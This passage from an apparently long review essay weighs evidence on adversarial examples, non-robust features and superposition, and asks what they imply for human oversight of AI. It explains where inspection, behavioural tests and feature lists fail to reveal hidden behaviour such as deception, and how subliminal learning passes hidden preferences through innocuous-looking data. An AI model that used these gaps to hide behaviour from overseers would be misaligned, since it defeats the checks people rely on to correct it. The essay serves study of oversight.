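The attacks also pointed in almost exactly the direction that the overlaps between classes predict, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). This match is less impressive than it sounds because the toy network is linear, and a gradient attack on a linear network should find the best direction whether or not the classes overlap.

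A replication posted on LessWrong in 2026 found the same close match when m equalled k, though those attacks usually failed. The replicators reproduced all three main claims about the toy task, including the fall in robustness as classes become more crowded, but some of their numbers differ. Accuracy under attack was 18.7% for eight classes in two dimensions, a difference they attributed to longer training. For ten classes in five dimensions it was 70.5%, which they attributed to using a stronger attack that the paper describes but its released code had left out.

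Stevinson and colleagues can also explain why attacks transfer between networks without requiring useful non-robust features. If two networks have the same overlaps between classes, the same perturbation works on both, even if one network's arrangement of the classes is a rotated copy of the other's. When the inputs varied independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs for neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. On this explanation, Nakkiran's attacks, which fooled one network but not ten others, might exploit overlaps specific to that network.

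For real images, the researchers trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches, and placed a layer of m dimensions just before the final classification. If class directions overlap, an attack that changes the network's classification from truck to car should also make "horse" or "ship" more or less likely. The researchers predicted these side effects from the overlaps and compared the predictions with the actual effects. In the CIFAR-10 results below, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2/255.

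| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy, untouched images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations support the theory because the overlaps predict an attack's side effects best when the classes are most crowded. The same trend appeared in two other architectures. It also appeared without a narrow layer when the researchers increased weight decay, a standard technique that discourages large weights. As weight decay reduced the network's activity from 29 effective dimensions to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Crowding is also common in practice. For example, an ordinary ResNet-18 sorts images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes using only 512 dimensions.

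Accuracy under attack is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the theory. Between the narrowest layer and the widest, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but the classifier remained almost as easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, because widening the layer raised accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted images from 50.2% to 77.2% but hardly changed accuracy under attack. The network may have stayed vulnerable because features still interfered in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, or because the attacks worked in some other way. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

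### Interference and the relabelled images

A theory of adversarial examples also has to explain why networks trained on relabelled adversarial images can classify normal photographs. Elhage and colleagues touch on this in their open questions and ask whether useful, non-robust features might be "an artifact of superposition". They refer to Gabriel Goh's work on the trade-off between usefulness and robustness in linear models.

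In a *Distill* comment on that trade-off, Goh gave a formula for how much an attack lowers a feature's correlation with the label. For a feature of the form aᵀx, scaled to have a variance of one, the drop is ε‖a‖*/‖a‖_Σ, where ε is the size of the attack, ‖a‖* is how far an attack of size one can move aᵀx, and ‖a‖_Σ is how much aᵀx varies across the data. A feature is fragile if an attacker can easily move it further than it normally varies.

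Goh applied this to pictures of trucks and frogs, using the images' principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. None stood out as both useful and non-robust, but Goh could build such features by combining components. One method adds up many non-robust directions that are each of little use, and Goh considered this method closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other mixes a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one.

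Feature A from the first worked example can serve as the robust part of such a mixture. Suppose a coordinate is +0.1 or −0.1 at random, and we add ten times its value to feature A and rescale the sum. The mixture has a correlation of about 0.49 with the label. An attacker who can shift each coordinate by 0.2 lowers this to about −1.06, and ten-elevenths of the drop comes from the random coordinate. The mixture is therefore useful and non-robust by the 2019 definition, although the random coordinate carries no information about the label.

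If the interfering features are unrelated to the first, the row (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) has the same structure, with one output depending on a feature that matters and, slightly, on many that do not. The MIT group's reply to Goh, that the fixed-rule network would have learnt the wrong labels from such mixtures, therefore also applies to interference. In the example with 100 interfering features, the attack also moves the first feature slightly in the intended direction. This slight movement cannot explain the network's success on normal photographs, because the fixed rule prevents faint traces of robust features from helping.

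In a table of phenomena that superposition might explain, Gorton and Lewis propose that attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", from which a new network can learn. They do not test this. The explanation could work if the features that overlap with "ship" inside a network also tend to accompany ships in photographs. The toy networks offer some support, since they place co-occurring features side by side when they lack the room to keep them at right angles. Stevinson and colleagues likewise found that similar classes, such as cat and dog, lay closer together in their image classifiers.

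Even so, the useful features in the combination would have to be weak enough in normal photographs for a small attack to outweigh them, because the fixed rule stops faint copies of large, visible features from helping. That would make them non-robust features in the 2019 sense, and Gorton and Lewis's explanation would then depend on the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. Superposition could still explain why a network is so sensitive to these patterns, and why some attacks succeed without using them.

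Stevinson and colleagues present their account as a complement to explanations based on the data. They argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the answer. This is a different claim about the source of brittleness, but they do not train new networks on relabelled attacks in their main experiments, so they leave the 2019 result unexplained. Researchers could test whether interference explains it by repeating the fixed-rule experiment in a toy network, where they know every feature and control which ones occur together. Interference alone could explain the result if the interfering features were unrelated to the classes and a new network still learnt to classify untouched inputs.

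## What the dispute means for human oversight of models

Oversight means people checking what a model does and why, well enough to catch and correct faults. The worry that non-robust features undermine it comes down to an argument in four steps:

1. Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the right answer.
2. Some of these features mean nothing to people.
3. An overseer who inspects the training data, the model's behaviour or the internal features that researchers have named will miss them.
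4. Oversight that depends on human understanding therefore has gaps.

Even if every step of the argument holds, a gap in human oversight is dangerous only if something harmful depends on the features people miss. The 2019 experiments didn't test whether anything does. A faint pattern that helps a classifier tell cats from ships has no obvious connection with deception or misuse.

### Fragile correlations

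Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, covered the 2019 paper and the whole *Distill* exchange in issue 62 of the Alignment Newsletter that August. Shah accepted the paper's explanation and reported being more confident in its claims than its authors were. Shah wrote that overfitting can certainly cause adversarial examples, and that Nakkiran's black and white images are a clear case. But networks trained on large, varied datasets usually don't overfit much, and they still have adversarial examples. Shah attributed this to models and people using different features.

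Superposition could also explain why adversarial examples persist, a possibility Shah did not consider. Elhage and colleagues later argued that interference between overlapping features can leave a network vulnerable even with unlimited data. The persistence of adversarial examples is therefore weaker evidence for Shah's view than Shah thought, though the relabelling experiment still supports that view.

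Shah also strongly agreed with Hendrycks and Gilmer that models fail in new conditions because they rely on superficial correlations. Shah preferred to call these correlations "fragile", since they are real and hold on test images, and fail only when conditions change. Non-robust features are then one of many kinds of fragile correlation, and some of the others are easy to understand, such as the grass a classifier uses to recognise cows. There is good evidence that training rewards whatever predicts the answer, but this alone doesn't make the resulting features incomprehensible.

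### Whether different minds share concepts

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of minds, human and artificial, will settle on the same abstractions. If so, there is reason to expect that people could understand most of a model's concepts. An abstraction here is a summary that discards most of the detail about a thing but keeps what helps predict its effects elsewhere. For example, an astronomer working out a planet's orbit can treat the star as a point with a mass, and the same summary works for every other distant object.

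A LessWrong survey of the evidence argues that adversarial examples are not a serious counterexample. It cites the 2019 paper's example of two clouds of data, where adversarial training turns the boundary between the classes to roughly match the obvious difference between their centres. On this reading, the ordinary classifier gives differences the wrong weight because of the data it learnt from. The survey places this error in a "valley of confused abstractions", an idea based on a graph by Chris Olah. Very simple models are easy to interpret, somewhat stronger ones are harder because they cannot express the concepts they need, and models near human level are easier again. Beyond that level, models' concepts may become alien. The survey's author doubts that more data of the same kind would fix the problem, and agrees with Ilyas and colleagues that training must build in human assumptions.

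In the comments, Wentworth expected that people could use even an AI's unfamiliar concepts, at least until its hardware can handle abstractions too large for a human brain. This contradicts the claim that some predictive features mean nothing to people, but people could still fail to notice those features, or need instruments and time to make sense of them.

The experiments on non-robust features don't settle whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Different architectures learn many of the same faint patterns, so networks converge on something that people don't share. But Li and colleagues found that patterns learnt under one kind of training were of little use under others, and under the hypothesis an abstraction is natural only if very different learners find it. Non-robust features may therefore not be natural abstractions. In that case the experiments wouldn't refute the hypothesis,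 but it would give an overseer less reassurance, because a model could still rely on features that aren't natural.

### What inspection misses

Looking at training data can mislead an overseer about what a network will learn. Anyone checking the 2019 fixed-rule images would have expected the network to learn the shifted labels, but on normal photographs it gave the true class far more often than the shifted one.

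Ordinary tests of behaviour can miss faults too. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack M. Davis (2024) describes an experiment from "Adversarial Spheres" in which every data point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network must tell which. After training on a million points, one network made no errors on 10 million samples. But its boundary between the spheres was an ellipsoid, and most of its axes were so far off that some points on the spheres fell on the wrong side. The tests missed this fault even though the task involves nothing alien to humans, since a point's distance from the centre gives the answer.

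Stanislav Fort (2024) makes a similar point about AI alignment in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*. Fort argues that people and classifiers agree extremely well on ordinary tests, and that the inputs on which they disagree are very numerous in absolute terms but almost impossible to find by chance.

Overseers with the right tools can detect many of the features they don't understand. They can run a gradient attack, and if a tiny change to the input reverses the answer, they know that the model depends on something fragile, even if they can't say what it is. A list of named internal features leaves out the unexplained ones, but a tool such as a sparse autoencoder finds both kinds, so an overseer can count the unexplained ones and measure how much they affect an answer.

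### Adversarial training as a remedy

Davis asks whether better training could remove the mismatch, and revisits a 2018 disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent writers on AI alignment. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard training method, to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, which a powerful intelligence could find and exploit. He thought more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work given enough of both.

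Davis leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They trained classifiers to resist changes of length up to 10, then attacked them with changes of length up to 30 (two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130). The attacks also changed what people reported seeing when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of length 30 did not. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that also meant something to people.

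One commenter on the essay thought that adversarial training only patches symptoms by making a model rely less on certain features. For example, Hendrycks and Gilmer had noted in *Distill* that training against small pixel changes can make a classifier more vulnerable to fog, which alters an image smoothly over large areas. An overseer gains little if the model has only switched from one fragile feature to another.

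The same commenter doubted that the method could teach an AI system to judge whether a situation is good. With images, adversarial training assumes that a picture close to a labelled photograph should get the same label. Nobody has a comparable rule for situations, or a list of the changes a superintelligent optimiser might make. Asking people to judge each case would be slow, and human judgement might have adversarial examples of its own. This objection applies to Davis's own motivating case, in which an AI system searches a huge number of possible actions for the one that a learned function rates highest. A function that is right about almost every ordinary action could still be badly wrong about the one the search finds.

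Another commenter objected that the excessive attention to fine detail fades in larger models. A very large vision transformer relied on shape rather than texture in 87% of cases where the two conflicted, compared with 96% for people. The first commenter suspected that researchers had deliberately corrected the bias toward texture, so scale alone might not explain the change. The first commenter accepted that adversarial examples might remain, and the second said they definitely would, though they would look less strange.

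In a separate LessWrong thread, a commenter offered to bet money that they could make adversarial examples that fool one network but neither people nor a second network. Nakkiran had in effect done this in 2019, using ten other networks. Such attacks count against the idea that every adversarial perturbation is a useful feature. They don't count against adversarial training as a remedy, because it penalises any small change that fools the model, whatever the cause.

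*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It attributes adversarial examples to a mismatch between human and machine concepts, in which the images that a network counts as cats fill so much of the space of possible images that any other picture is extremely close to one of them. If so, the network's concept of a cat would be far larger than the human one, and the two would agree only on the tiny fraction of possible images that resemble photographs. The squiggles would then be more than small irregularities at the edge of a mostly correct concept.

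### Human sensitivity to the same changes

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues at Google and DeepMind tested whether the small changes that fool networks also affect people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They computed attacks on a group of networks and showed the altered images to human participants. The ranges in the table below are 95% confidence intervals.

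| Experiment | What participants saw | Largest change per pixel (scale of 0–255) | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One image, shown briefly, altered towards a wrong class | 32 | 38 | Errors 4 to 9 points more common than when the same alteration was flipped top to bottom |
| 2 | Two versions of an image, such as a cat, one altered to look more like a cat to a network and one less | 2 to 16 | 389 | Choices 3 to 5 points above chance |
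| 3 | Two versions of an image, one altered towards a wrong class and one with the same alteration mirrored | 2 to 16 | 396 | Choices 5 to 7 points above chance |
| 4 | Two versions of an image, altered towards two different wrong classes | 2 to 16 | 389 | Choices 5 to 7 points above chance |

In the last three experiments, participants had unlimited time to choose which version of a picture looked more like a given class. The fourth experiment is the most convincing. Participants chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which class the researchers asked about, so they can't simply have been picking the more distorted one.

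The effect was small. In the fourth experiment, when pixels were changed by at most two levels, participants made the choice that the attack favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to make the attacks made that choice 85.3% of the time. People also made few mistakes when they only had to say what an altered picture showed. Because the attacks had to work on several networks at once, they probably relied on patterns that many networks share, so the experiments provide little evidence about the quirks of any single network.

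Earlier evidence that people and machines agree was less reliable. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues found that people's agreement with networks was weak and depended on which images and answer options researchers chose. When they controlled for these choices, agreement fell almost to chance. This mainly weakens the evidence from studies in which people guessed how a machine would label a nonsense picture. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler changes to images and more careful controls, and still found an effect.

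The results weaken the claim that non-robust features mean nothing to people, since human vision responds to at least some of the same patterns. But people can respond to a pattern without understanding it. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. An overseer who felt the same way could not explain what a model had detected.

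The experiments also give some support to the commenter's worry that human judgement can be attacked. Veerabadran and colleagues note that a weak effect on each person could still be reliable across a population. They suggest that images might be altered to make someone look more trustworthy, but they did not test this. They asked people which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like a cat, whereas a reviewer deciding whether a model's behaviour is acceptable usually has far more information.

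### Listing every feature

Casper draws a different practical lesson for interpretability from Elhage and colleagues. He doubts that intuitive concepts can fully explain a non-robust network, so he favours training networks to be more robust and interpretable from the start over relying on people to work out what an ordinary network has learnt. This advice doesn't depend on every non-robust feature being incomprehensible, but following it usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

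Elhage and colleagues hope instead to list all of a model's features. With a complete list, researchers could make claims about everything the model computes and might show that it has no machinery for, say, deliberate deception. Testing can't guarantee this, because it covers only the inputs that someone tries.

A list of a model's features would be less useful if it included entries that nobody understands, and Elhage and colleagues' definition of a feature deliberately allows such entries. Suppose a model has a million features and reviewers can explain 99% of them. To rule out deception, a reviewer would have to show that none of the remaining 10,000 contributes to it, alone or in combination. The reviewer could switch each one off and see what changes, or flag any answer that depends heavily on unexplained features. Both would be useful, but switching features off covers only the inputs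 that someone tries, and the list was meant to provide a guarantee. The theory of artefacts that Buckner calls for in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* might let researchers account for some of these entries without finding human concepts that match them.

Work on language models raises a more basic doubt about whether a complete list of features exists. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of recent research, reports that sparse autoencoders of different sizes capture different aspects of a model and don't converge on one standard set of features. It also reports that models represent refusal, their tendency to decline certain requests, as a cone of many directions, which can have more dimensions in larger models. A list that gives each feature a single direction would split refusal across several entries, and a reviewer might not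 see that those entries belong together.

If superposition causes most adversarial examples, separating the overlapping features could improve both robustness and understanding, but only if it changes the network itself. A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network as easy to fool as before. Removing the overlap from the original network would help with both, but it would require dropping features or making the network larger. Separation also would not make every feature understandable. If one of the overlapping features is a faint pattern of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues described, separating it lets researchers study it on its own, but they still have to work out what it is.

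### From image classifiers to language models

Nearly all the evidence about useful non-robust features comes from image classifiers. Casper limits the conclusion about uninterpretable features to vision. Davis writes in a footnote that much the same will be true of other tasks, but gives no evidence.

The first step of the argument applies easily to language models, because they learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, which rewards using any pattern that improves the prediction. The definition of a non-robust feature is harder to apply, because it depends on which changes an attacker may make. An attacker can change a pixel by an amount too small to see, but a reader can see when a word has changed. Li and colleagues' results on training without labels are another reason for caution, because learning to predict text also uses no labels, at least until developers fine-tune the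 model on chosen answers.

LessWrong's *Adversarial Examples* page collects posts about strange weaknesses in other AI systems. Strong Go programs lose to unusual strategies, and odd strings of text make language models malfunction. Neither weakness is good evidence for useful features that people can't understand. A human player learnt one of the Go strategies and won with it, so people can evidently understand that weakness. The odd strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", seem to cause trouble because they rarely appeared in the models' training data, which makes that weakness more like a bug.

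Subliminal learning looks closer to the relabelling experiment. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes picked up the preference, though a person checking its training data would have seen only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2019 paper and the work on superposition among related research on entangled representations, but does not test a connection.

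They found that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect varied with the size of this addition, called its rank. In one test with the open-weight model Qwen, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves before training. After training on the numbers, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. For other animals, the effect peaked at other ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. When the researchers removed the prompt used in training, the share at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

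Nief and colleagues could not examine the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent effects, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. For open-weight models, though, subliminal learning is a poor parallel to non-robust features. The numbers carry information about the model that generated them rather than about wolves, whereas the patterns in the relabelled images helped several different architectures classify unaltered photographs.
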